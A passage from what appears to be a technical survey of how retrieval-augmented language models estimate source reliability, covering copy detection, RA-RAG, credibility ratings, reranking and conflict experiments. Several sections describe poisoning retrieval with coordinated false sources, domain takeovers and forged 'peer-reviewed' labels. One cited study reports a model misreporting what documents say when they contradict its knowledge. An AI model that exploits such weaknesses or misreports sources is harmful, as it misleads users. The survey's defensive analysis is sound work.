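| Same false answer | 0.009 | 0.242 | 27 |
| Different answers | 0.501 | 0.100 | 0.2 |

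Independent sources give the same false answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3/10, or 0.009, since both must be wrong and give the same one of ten possible false answers. A copier repeats the original's mistakes, so each shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by 27, while each shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.3. If two sources give the same ten answers, the odds rise by a factor of 19 when all ten are true and by a factor of about 150,000 when three are false.

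Reliable sources often agree without copying, and the formula accounts for that. For two sources of reliability 0.95, ten shared true answers multiply the odds of copying by only 1.5, but a single shared false answer multiplies them by 160. In Dong and colleagues' example, two sources share three correct answers and differ on two others, and the probability that they are independent is 92%.

The answers that two sources share can also help identify which one copied from the other. If these answers are much more or much less accurate than one source's answers overall, that source is more likely to be the copier.

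The algorithm then counts only the part of each vote that is probably independent. It takes the sources one at a time and multiplies each source's weight by 1 − cP for every earlier source, where P is the probability of copying between the two and c is the share of answers that a copier copies. If c is 0.8 and copying is certain, the first of three linked sources gets a full vote, the second gets a fifth of a vote, and the third gets a twenty-fifth. A copier keeps a little weight because it may have found this answer itself.

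The vote determines which shared answers are judged false, and the vote depends on which sources copied, so this calculation has to go inside the loop. Dong and colleagues stress that it must be included from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copiers wins the early votes, and the false answers it shares with them, which are the best evidence of copying, are judged true.

They tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked the author lists for 100 of the 1,263 books against the covers. A simple vote among the shops gave the right authors for 71% of those 100 books. Estimating each shop's accuracy raised this to 79%. Allowing for copying without estimating accuracy helped more, raising it to 83%. Doing both gave 87%, and also counting similar author lists as partial agreement gave 89%. A vote among the ten most copied shops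 was right for only 58% of the books.

The reliability estimates were useful but too high. For 46 shops with enough books in the checked sample, the best version of the algorithm estimated average accuracy at 61%, when it was actually 54%. A system that bases its confidence on such estimates would be too confident in answers that overrated sources support.

Copy detection also needs pairs of sources that answer many of the same questions. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common, and the algorithm classified 508 of those as probably dependent. Two websites that a search engine returns for one query may have no other overlapping content for a program to compare.

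### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the loop to a large part of the web. They used 16 programs, called extractors, to pull 2.8 billion simple statements out of more than two billion web pages. Each statement had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". From these statements they estimated the reliability of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

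The extractors made far more mistakes than the pages did. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors read the eight pages, and because some misread them, each nationality is extracted 12 times. A loop that treats every combination of page and extractor as a source therefore starts with a tie, and it lowers its reliability estimates for accurate pages because of the extractors' mistakes.

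The Google team therefore estimated at each step both whether a page makes a statement and whether the statement is true. Their model gives less weight to an extractor that often reports statements other extractors don't find on the same page. Once it has estimated what the pages say, it gives the answer on the four American pages a probability of 99.5%, against the answer on the two Kenyan pages. A retrieval-augmented model can similarly misread a good page, and a loop that uses only the model's answers would attribute the error to the page.

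Most pages also contain too few statements to score, with three quarters yielding fewer than five. The team pooled such pages with others from the same website, which gives a steadier estimate but hides differences between a site's reliable and unreliable pages.

Unusually, the paper measures calibration. The team checked statements against Freebase, a large database of facts, and counted a statement as false if Freebase had a different value for it. They then grouped the statements by predicted probability and averaged the squared gap between probability and accuracy. When every source started with the same default reliability, the best version of the model had an average squared gap of 0.021, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points. When each source's starting reliability was based on how many of its statements were in Freebase, the average fell to 0.0039, or about 6 points.

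The gain is large, and the birthplace example suggests why. If the loop had started with the fact that Obama was born in Hawaii, Source 2 would have had an advantage over Source 3 and the tie-break would have mattered less. However, part of the gain may be specific to the test, because Freebase was used both to set the starting scores and to do much of the marking.

The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for reliability. The team checked 100 random sites with reliability scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, though only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Twelve of the 100 had scored well mostly by stating trivial facts, for example that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi.

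The model's main limitation was that it treated web sources as independent, so two sites that took their data from the same place would raise each other's scores. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues write that copy detection could not yet handle billions of web sources.

### RA-RAG: one vote per source

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to retrieval-augmented language models with a system called RA-RAG. The final version appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Unlike the designs described earlier, RA-RAG starts by dividing the index by source and searching each part separately. A source can be as broad as a news site or as narrow as one person's social media account.

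For each question, the language model reads the top three documents from one source and gives a short answer, or replies "I don't know" if they don't contain one. It then does the same for the next source. Each source gets one vote, however many pages it has.

A filter then checks each answer against the documents the model was given. Without the filter, the model often answers from its own parameters, and the source's reliability is judged on an answer that isn't in its documents. Hwang and colleagues measured this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on quiz questions for which the retrieved documents were irrelevant. The model should have declined every time, but it answered 26% of the questions correctly and made up answers to another 23%. The filter uses AlignScore, a model that rates how well a text agrees with a document, and changes poorly supported answers to "I don't know". It cut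 the two figures to about 4% and 5%.

The filter checks whether a document supports an answer, so it can't remove a false answer that a false document states clearly. When the documents contained misinformation, the model repeated the planted answer for 76% of the questions, and 71% remained after filtering.

Next, RA-RAG groups answers by meaning, so that "November 2018" and "11/2018" count as the same answer. A second language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.

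RA-RAG estimates reliability in advance by holding repeated rounds of weighted voting on a set of test questions. All sources start with a weight of 1. After each round, a source's estimated reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, excluding questions it didn't answer. Its new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. When a user asks a question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable until four have answered, then holds a weighted vote among those four.

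Hwang and colleagues tested the system on simulated sources. They took questions from three standard collections, including Natural Questions, and used GPT-4o-mini to write true and false documents for each one. Every source had documents for a random 60% of the questions. They ran the loop on 200 questions to estimate reliability and tested the system on another 1,400.

In one set-up, the sources' reliabilities varied continuously around an average of 0.6. RA-RAG, with GPT-4o-mini as its language model, correctly answered 59.7% of the Natural Questions set with five such sources, 72.7% with ten, and 76.8% with 1,000. A vote among all 1,000 sources reached 78.0% but used more than a hundred times as much text. Taking the four most reliable sources, whether or not they had anything relevant, gave 68.9%.

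The improvement probably comes more from selecting reliable sources than from agreement among them. Among 1,000 sources drawn from that distribution, about 14 would have a reliability above 0.95, but a group of five would usually have none. Once RA-RAG can consult four nearly perfect sources on most questions, the limit on its accuracy is how well the language model reads the documents. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini extracted the right answer from true documents for only about 79% of the Natural Questions set, or 75% after filtering.

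The harder set-up had nine sources of only two kinds. "Hammers" gave true information 90% of the time and "adversaries" 10% of the time. These are the results on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B:

| Adversaries among nine sources | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Vote using true reliabilities | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 45.7% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 36.8% |
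| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 20.1% |

With one adversary, weighting sources by reliability brings no benefit. With more than four, the unweighted vote gets worse quickly, but RA-RAG does as well as a system that knows every source's true reliability. Even that system gets worse as reliable sources ("hammers") become scarce. When only two are left, neither has a document for 16% of the questions.

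RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also has the language model read passages separately, then combines keywords from its answers without weighting the sources. Hwang and colleagues describe it as the first defence of this kind with a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee, which holds if most of the retrieved passages are trustworthy. With seven adversaries, RobustRAG did worse than the language model alone, which scored 25.3% without any documents. The test deliberately broke the condition that most passages are trustworthy, so the poor results don't count against the guarantee.

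RobustRAG also drew its ten passages from the whole index, in which each simulated source had three documents with the same answer. One source with a false answer could therefore supply three of the ten passages. RA-RAG gives each source only one vote, but someone could still get three votes by publishing the same false answer on three websites.

### When the false sources agree

The nine-source result, in which the loop seems to identify the reliable sources even when they are a minority, depends on how the simulation generates false answers. According to an appendix to the paper, GPT-4o-mini wrote nine different wrong answers to each question, and each source due to be wrong picked one of them at random.

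An adversary therefore gives each of the ten possible answers, including the right one, 10% of the time, the same as guessing at random. Two hammers that both have documents agree on 81% of questions, while any pair that includes an adversary agrees on 10%. Because only the hammers regularly match one another, the loop finds them easily, even when there are few.

If the adversaries coordinate and all give the same wrong answer whenever they are wrong, two of them agree on 82% of questions, about as often as two hammers do. With five adversaries, four hammers and an answer from every source, the false answer wins the first vote on roughly two questions in three. The adversaries match the winning answers about 73% of the time and the hammers about 33%, so the adversaries get nearly three times the weight in the second round, where the false answer wins more than nine times in ten. The loop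 ends up rating the adversaries as the reliable sources and the hammers at about 10%.

Sources can have this effect without intending to coordinate. Five websites that print the same faulty press release would have it on the questions the release covers, and sites that regularly draw on one bad database would have it on many questions. RA-RAG has no step that looks for copying. Dong and colleagues' test would treat the adversaries' shared mistakes as strong evidence of copying, but only if the algorithm already had some estimate of which answers were mistakes. Without outside information, a coordinated majority makes the hammers' answers look like the mistakes.

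Some checked answers would probably solve the problem, as they did in Knowledge-Based Trust. If the operator knew the answers to 20 of the 200 test questions, a hammer would get about 18 of them right and an adversary about two. Starting weights based on those scores would favour the hammers from the first vote. Outside ratings of websites could also set the starting weights.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on three real sources. Two were politicians whose statements the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and the third was an account on X that posts breaking news. The system turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, fetched the top 20 results from Google News, and had GPT-4o-mini answer the question from those results.

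| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share actually true | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 95% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93% |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 80% |

The estimates rank the three sources correctly and are close enough to separate a very unreliable source from a fairly reliable one. For the X account, a fifth of the individual verdicts were wrong, but the estimate is off by only 8 points because errors in the two directions partly cancelled. Hwang and colleagues attribute the better results for the politicians to the large amount of published material about their claims. Some of that material may well have reported the fact-checkers' own verdicts, which would make the test easier. The researchers expect the method to perform poorly on specialised subjects, where there are few other sources to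 compare.

These real sources were also an easier test than the coordinated adversaries because the other voters were news sites, most of which had no reason to repeat the politicians' false claims as true. The experiment therefore supports using a reasonably good set of sources to rate a new one, but gives little evidence about sets in which most sources share an error. The ratings can also go out of date because RA-RAG estimates them in advance. If someone hacks a reliable account, its posts keep their high weight until the next update.

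### From votes to confidence

RA-RAG's weights can also favor the less likely answer when its reliability estimates are exactly right. In the earlier yes-or-no example, three independent sources of reliability 0.7 support answer A and one of reliability 0.95 supports answer B. For a question with two possible answers, the linear weight is 2w − 1. Each source for A gets 0.4 and the source for B gets 0.9, so A wins by 1.2 to 0.9. By Bayes' rule, however, B has a 60% probability of being correct. RA-RAG itself would set N to 4, the number of sources, which makes the weight 4w − 1, and A would win by 5.4 to 2.8.

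This happens because a linear weight rises too slowly near the top of the scale. A source that is never wrong would get a weight of 1 and still lose to the three weaker sources. On a yes-or-no question, the Bayesian weight is log(p/(1−p)), which makes the source of reliability 0.95 count as much as about three and a half of the others. An advantage of the linear weight is that a source the loop wrongly rates as perfect can't outvote all the others. With eleven possible answers, both methods choose A. The difference between them matters most on questions with few possible answers, such as the yes-or-no checks that Hwang and colleagues ran on real claims.

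It would be natural to show users the winner's share of the vote as the system's confidence, but the share is not a probability. With weights of Nw − 1 and N set to the number of possible answers, the four-source example gives:

| Situation | A's share of the vote | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers, independent sources | 57% | 40% |
| Eleven possible answers, independent sources | 68% | 98% |
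| Eleven possible answers, two of A's backers copied the third | 68% | 10% |

The share of answers that agree is too high in one case, too low in another, and doesn't change if two of the sources are copies. It is also 100% whenever all the answers match, even if only one source, with reliability 0.6, gave an answer.

A developer could instead put the estimated reliabilities into Bayes' rule, but the result would be far too confident wherever the sources copied one another. The developer could also take several hundred questions with known answers, group them by vote share, and record how often the system answered correctly in each group. Hwang and colleagues scored their system only on whether its responses contained the right answer, so their results don't show how well calibrated either figure would be.

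## Reputation ratings as a guide to reliability

A coordinated majority can mislead any algorithm that judges sources only by how often they agree. Outside ratings could correct this, because a rater's opinion of a website needn't depend on how many other websites repeat its answers. But a rating records a source's reputation, so a system that uses it as a probability assumes that reputation matches reliability.

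### Who rates sources, and what they score

NewsGuard, which rates news sources, was founded by Steven Brill, a journalist, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*. According to its *News Reliability Ratings*, it covers more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. The raters are trained journalists whose work goes through several layers of review, and the company calls itself strictly nonpartisan in its *Global Leader in Information Reliability*. NewsGuard rates each publisher on each of its criteria and combines the results into a total score from 0 to 100, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of an outlet's claims are true.

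Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent organisation in the United States, rates outlets and publishes a written profile of each one's history, ownership, political leaning and failed fact checks. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) reports that volunteers write the profiles using a published method, and that the profiles cover everything from small local newspapers to international organisations.

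Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", whose use in articles they have repeatedly debated. They discuss each source and assign it a category, such as "generally reliable" or "generally unreliable", but no numerical score. Some outlets have more than one entry. For example, Fox News's coverage of politics and science is listed separately from its other news.

Links between websites can be used to rate sites without a panel of raters. Google's researchers found that PageRank was almost unrelated to accuracy, as described earlier, but links can help when they are used specifically to find unreliable sites. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, cite a method by Williams and colleagues that combined the web's link structure with social media data. The method identified unreliable sites with an accuracy of 0.819, compared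 with 0.782 for the language model GPT-3.5.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's, and concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites. They merged the sets into one list of 11,520 websites, using statistical methods to fill in missing ratings. But a system needs more than relative quality. Two raters could rank every outlet in the same order while one thinks the best is right 99% of the time and the other thinks 80%.

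The raters may not be independent either, since they can read the same fact checks and one another's verdicts. Merging lists can make this worse. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines many lists, the largest of which has 11,519 domains. Lin and colleagues' merged list has one more, so the two are probably the same list. If so, any rater included in the merged list counts twice if its own list is also in the collection.

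Human experts tend to rate left-leaning sites higher in Yang and Menczer's data, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the experts are politically biased or those sites are more accurate. Yang and Menczer cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand that counts against a strong bias. Participants' ratings of news sources reflected their own ideology, but the combined ratings from both political sides correlated strongly with the experts'.

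### Asking a language model for the rating

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Yang and Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all released in 2024 and since superseded. They gave each model only a website's domain name and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. The test covered the 7,523 websites from Lin and colleagues' list that were also in a ranking of the 5.5 million most popular sites.

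On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79 (1 would mean identical rankings). The average correlation between a model and the human experts was only 0.50.

If the models departed from the experts independently of one another, two models that each correlate 0.50 with the experts should correlate about 0.25 with each other. The observed correlation is 0.79, which implies a correlation of (0.79 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.72 between their departures from the experts. By the formula for the effective number of sources, nine such models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent raters. This figure is rough because it treats the experts' ratings as the truth and rank correlations as ordinary ones, but it suggests that asking several models adds little. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from similar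 training data, in which case their ratings repeat the outlet's existing reputation.

Models sometimes rated the wrong organisation. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. In a hand check of 200 sites, smaller models made more such mistakes than larger ones from the same company, while larger models more often declined to give a rating. Wording may also affect ratings. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with NewsGuard and MBFC and found patterns in the language that the models associate with credibility.

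To measure political bias, Yang and Menczer took 2,683 sites whose audiences they could place on a scale from Democratic to Republican, and subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more favorably than right-leaning ones. Telling a model that it was a Republican produced the opposite bias in all nine. Telling it that it was an Independent removed any significant bias in five and brought the ratings closer to the experts'. Since the experts are the baseline, the method can't detect a bias shared by the experts and the models. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt) adds a second baseline by surveying people from different political camps about 47 outlets.

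Much less is known about bias between languages. Yang and Menczer, whose experiments mainly concern the United States, caution that their results may not apply to other countries or to news in other languages.

### Multiplying the retrieval score

The simplest way to use a rating is to change which documents the model reads. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source:

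score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

They set λ by hand, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system retrieves the 15 most similar documents and keeps the five with the highest scores. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.57, so it ranks above an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.8, which scores 0.24.

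The test used ten queries and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Relevance meant a match of topic, so this gain does not directly measure truth. The share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. Results got worse for two queries, and every query still returned at least one misleading document.

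Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that they did no significance test and chose the values of λ without checking them against any independent measure of credibility. They also acknowledge that all the misleading documents in the main test carried low-rated labels, so some success was built into the design, and that an attacker who labels a false document as peer-reviewed escapes the penalty.

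Such a multiplier also differs from the weight that probability theory gives. Moving from established news to peer-reviewed work raises a document's score by 27%. If λ were the source's reliability on a yes-or-no question, the source's answer would multiply the odds of that answer by 3 for established news and by 19 for peer-reviewed work. The prompt also includes the five documents without their scores, so the ratings affect which evidence is chosen but don't directly affect the model's confidence.

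### Labels in the prompt

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, keep all the documents and put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each. Three things go into the label: relevance R, age T and source reliability S, with R and S on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The label is

min( max(R − floor(T/threshold), 1), S )

so a document loses a level of relevance each time its age passes another multiple of the threshold, and it can never rank above its source. With a threshold of one year, a highly relevant article that is 18 months old drops from 3 to 2, and if its source is rated 1 the label is "low". The formula doesn't record why. A model that sees "low" can't tell an unreliable source from a reliable but outdated one, although the two call for different confidence.

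One of their tests had 480 multiple-choice news questions, with real articles labelled high and machine-written fake ones labelled low. When three quarters of the articles were fake, ChatGPT got 23.1% right without labels, about the same as guessing among four options, and 40.8% with them. LLaMA-2-70B, an open model of the time, fell from 43.0% without labels to 27.9% with them. These models had no training in what the labels meant.

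Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,000 labelled examples in which GPT-3.5 had written explanations that referred to the labels. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 61.3% on the same test, while a version given the labels without fine-tuning scored 31.5%. The training labels reflected only relevance, so the models seem to have learned to follow a label whatever it stood for. This is useful when an operator's ratings are good, and in this test they were perfect by construction, but it is dangerous when the ratings are bad.

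### Changing the attention weights

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, act inside the model. Each document has a credibility score s, which they rescale to

(s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The method multiplies the model's attention weights on each document's tokens by this number, then rescales the weights so they still add up to one. It does this only in some attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. Deng and colleagues choose these heads by taking 100 questions with a false document in the input, setting the attention to that document to zero in one head at a time, and measuring how far the probability of the false answer drops.

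They tested the method with four Wikipedia passages and one false document that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5 also read each document and gave it a score. These are the shares of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

| Input and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| Four Wikipedia passages | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| With one false document, scores unused | 16.0% | 36.8% |
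| With one false document, scores in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| With one false document, low-scored documents removed | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| With one false document, CrAM | 30.7% | 62.2% |

The model did worse with one false document among five than with no documents. CrAM recovered most of the loss, but removing low-scored documents also recovered much of it. CrAM outperformed removal by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across the three models and two sets of questions.

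The rescaling is relative, which suits a test with one obviously bad document. If a system applied it to three good sources with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, the multipliers would be 1, 0.4 and 0. The chosen heads would ignore the third source, even though its score is almost as high as the first's.

Deng and colleagues score individual documents, so two pages from the same site can have very different scores. *CrAM* assumes that good scores are available. *CrEst* (2025) is designed to estimate them for each passage without manual labels, drawing on weak supervision, which combines many noisy signals into one estimate.

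### A written background check

A numerical rating doesn't include the reasons for it. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed that a language model instead write a short profile of each source, like MBFC's, for people or fact-checking programs to read alongside the evidence. A profile can include details that a single score leaves out. For example, MBFC's entry on Rebel News mentions repeated false and misleading claims about Covid-19, which matter more for a question about vaccines than for one about an election date.

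Nichols and colleagues collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets so that researchers can test such profiles without paying for live searches. A model first drafts a profile of an outlet without searching. The system then searches the collection for facts such as the outlet's ownership and funding, and the model adds them to the profile one snippet at a time.

The generated profiles reproduced 24% to 30% of the facts in MBFC's own profiles, got 5% to 11% wrong, and omitted the rest. GPT-4o mini had the highest recall, at 29.9%, and an error rate of 9.0%, so about 77% of the facts its profiles addressed matched MBFC's. Access to the documents changed recall by −0.6 to +3.1 percentage points, depending on the model, which is a small change given that the collection deliberately includes the pages MBFC had cited. Because MBFC's profiles serve as the answer key, a model that repeats an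 MBFC error is scored as correct.

Two of the researchers also graded 108 profiles by hand without knowing which model had written them. Of the profiles of local news outlets, 71% scored at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing fact checks, which may well be true but would also be true of a newspaper that nobody had checked.

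### An outlet rated 0.9 that is right 60% of the time

All four methods can inherit a fault from site-wide ratings. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between judging credibility by individual piece of content, by source and by topic, and these can give different results for the same page.

Suppose a newspaper is correctly rated 0.9, meaning that 90% of its checkable claims are true. Tax law makes up 5% of those claims, and the paper is right on only 60% of them. It must then be right on about 91.6% of its other claims, since 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.916 = 0.90. A rater who checked 100 claims at random would see about five on tax law, two of them wrong, and would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

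For a yes-or-no question about tax, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Evidence for an answer | Confidence using 0.9 | Confidence using 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper alone | 90% | 60% |
| Three such newspapers agree independently | 99.9% | 77% |
| The newspaper, contradicted by a tax newsletter of reliability 0.8 | 69% | 27% |

In the last row, the site-wide rating makes the system choose the wrong side. The error matters less when there are many possible answers. If there are ten possible wrong answers, the system should have 99.7% confidence in an answer that three independent newspapers agree on, even if each newspaper is right only 60% of the time.

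An ordinary calibration test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the system reports 90% confidence for every answer it takes from this newspaper, and the questions follow the paper's own mix of subjects, 90% of those answers are true and the calibration error is zero. But if an accounting firm uses the system and half of the firm's questions are about tax, accuracy drops to about 76%. Tests need to measure calibration separately for each subject to catch this. Wikipedia's separate entries for some outlets are a step towards ratings by subject, but the subjects are broad.

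### Missing and outdated ratings

Lin and colleagues' 11,520 rated sites are a tiny part of the web. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust scored 5.6 million websites, nearly 500 times as many. NewsGuard's 95% figure refers to engagement with news, but a retriever searching for information about boiler parts or a village bridge will mostly find pages that no news rater has looked at. Language models don't fill this gap, because the less popular a site is, the more often they decline to rate it.

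The system must give unknown sources a default rating. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon use 0.35, which is below the 0.40 they give user posts. A careful new website would therefore start with a lower rating than an anonymous comment. A high default would be no safer, because anyone could escape a bad rating by registering a new domain.

Ratings also go out of date. Yang and Menczer note that some of the 11,520 rated sites are no longer active, and about 4,000 did not appear in the 2022 popularity ranking they used. Someone else can buy a lapsed domain name and publish anything under it while the old rating still applies. A hacked site poses the same problem for a shorter time. If a rater revisits each site once a year and sales happen at random times, the old rating will last an average of six months after a sale. During that time, the site's good reputation gives its false claims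 more influence than those of a site with no reputation.

### When prestige removes a correct minority

Suppose patients on a forum describe a side effect of a drug a year before any official leaflet mentions it. In the reranking system, a forum post that matched the query perfectly would score 0.40. A peer-reviewed article needs a similarity of only 0.43 to outrank it. If five such articles exist, all based on the original trial, the post never reaches the model. The model then receives five documents that agree and no sign that anyone disputes them.

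This makes agreement misleading even when each rating is reasonable, because the system checks for conflict only after using reputation to remove it. Weighting the evidence avoids this problem. If the trial is right 90% of the time on such questions, the articles that rely on it together contribute a factor of 9 against the side effect, because they count as one source. Ten patients who have not read one another's posts, each right only 60% of the time, contribute a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, in favour. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the side effect is about 87% likely to be real. If the patients had copied the idea from one original post, they would together contribute a factor of only 1.5, and the official view would be about 86% likely to be right.

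### Why a coarse rating can still help

Defenders of ratings reply that a system without them implicitly assumes that all sources are equally reliable, which is certainly false. Ratings can be wrong about many individual outlets and still be more accurate than that assumption.

Suppose half of all sources are right 90% of the time and half are right 50% of the time, and a rater puts one source in five in the wrong group. Without the ratings, a system should have 70% confidence in a single report on a yes-or-no question. With them, a source rated "good" is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, and one rated "poor" is right 58% of the time. The ratings let the system separate stronger answers from weaker ones, but it stays calibrated only if it reports 82% confidence for the "good" group. A system that assumed the ratings were always correct would report 90%.

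The experiments mostly support the defenders on accuracy. With GPT-3.5's imperfect scores, CrAM recovered 92% of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B lost to the false document on TriviaQA, and 86% on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 scored each document by reading it, however, so these results are better evidence for rating documents than for rating outlets. The best evidence on calibration is still that Knowledge-Based Trust improved when it started from outside information about each source.

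A system can also treat a rating as a starting point and revise it as claims are checked. Suppose an operator decides that the newspaper's 0.9 should count as much as ten checked claims, nine of them true. Staff then check 20 of its claims about tax and find 12 true. The estimate for tax becomes (9 + 12)/(10 + 20) = 0.70, still too high but much closer to 0.6. After 100 checked claims with 60 true, it would be 0.63. For a subject with no checked claims, the estimate stays at 0.9.

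## Experiments on which source a model believes

Rerankers, credibility labels and changes to attention all use a reliability rating from outside the model. Without one, the answer depends on how the model itself responds to conflicting documents. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. To study how models handle such conflicts, researchers give them contradictory documents, change one feature at a time, and record which answer the model gives.

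### Relevance, majority and memory

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models. They showed each model one paragraph arguing "yes" and one arguing "no", in both orders, and asked it to answer from those texts alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph argued for.

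In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs won much more often when their embeddings were closer to the question's. Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the paragraphs, using the added words "Thanks for reading!" as a control. Compared with the control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

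Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too heavily on relevance, because people do pay attention to references and tone when judging websites. But the prompts left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models often had little evidence of who had published a page. The models were also arguably right to ignore references that a language model had inserted. The effect of relevance is more worrying, because a retriever has already selected pages for their similarity to the question. A page written to match likely queries is therefore more likely both to be retrieved and to be believed.

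In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B different proportions of truthful and misleading passages. The model tended to give the answer that more passages supported. The truthful passages came from Wikipedia and contained the right answer, while ChatGPT wrote the misleading ones. In a separate test with equal numbers of each, all eight models did worse than they had without the misleading passages. The share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response fell by 11 percentage points for ChatGPT and by 29 for FLAN-UL2, an older open model. The experiments didn't vary who had written the passages, so they can't separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more text.

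Jin and colleagues also found a confirmation bias, in which models favoured passages that matched the answer they would have given from memory, whether or not it was right. In another test, every passage contradicted the remembered answer. Among responses that followed either memory or the passages, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer 51% of the time when that answer was wrong and 18% of the time when it was right. Jin and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. A simpler explanation may be that the false passages stated their answers more clearly. ChatGPT wrote those, while the passages correcting its wrong answers came from Wikipedia.

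*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a confirmation bias in which models adopt a source's mistake more often when they already find the wrong answer plausible. A model's memory comes partly from web pages, so a popular misconception can appear in both its memory and a retrieved page. Agreement between the two is then poor evidence that the answer is correct.

Models can also trust documents too little. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet had to report what institutional-style documents claimed. It reported claims as written 66.7% of the time when they contradicted its knowledge, about 32 percentage points less often than when they confirmed it. With step-by-step reasoning, it often treated the documents as parody or a thought experiment, and it also treated surprising but true claims as suspect.

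Training can change how a model handles conflicts. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions with conflicting passages, which raised its score on such questions from 43% to 70%. Their full method, which compares that model's output with that of another model trained to give misleading answers, reached 72%. However, ChatGPT had written the misleading passages, so the models could have learned to recognise its style.

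### Changing only the label

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) designed a test in which memory and style could have almost no effect. They tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. They made 7,440 pairs of tables, with each pair describing the same entity but differing in one detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the other gave it as 14 August 1987.

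The sources were fictional as well. A table might come from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, an invented local newspaper, a named individual, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between the two answers, A and B, and the researchers read off the probability it gave each letter. Their measure of source preference is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

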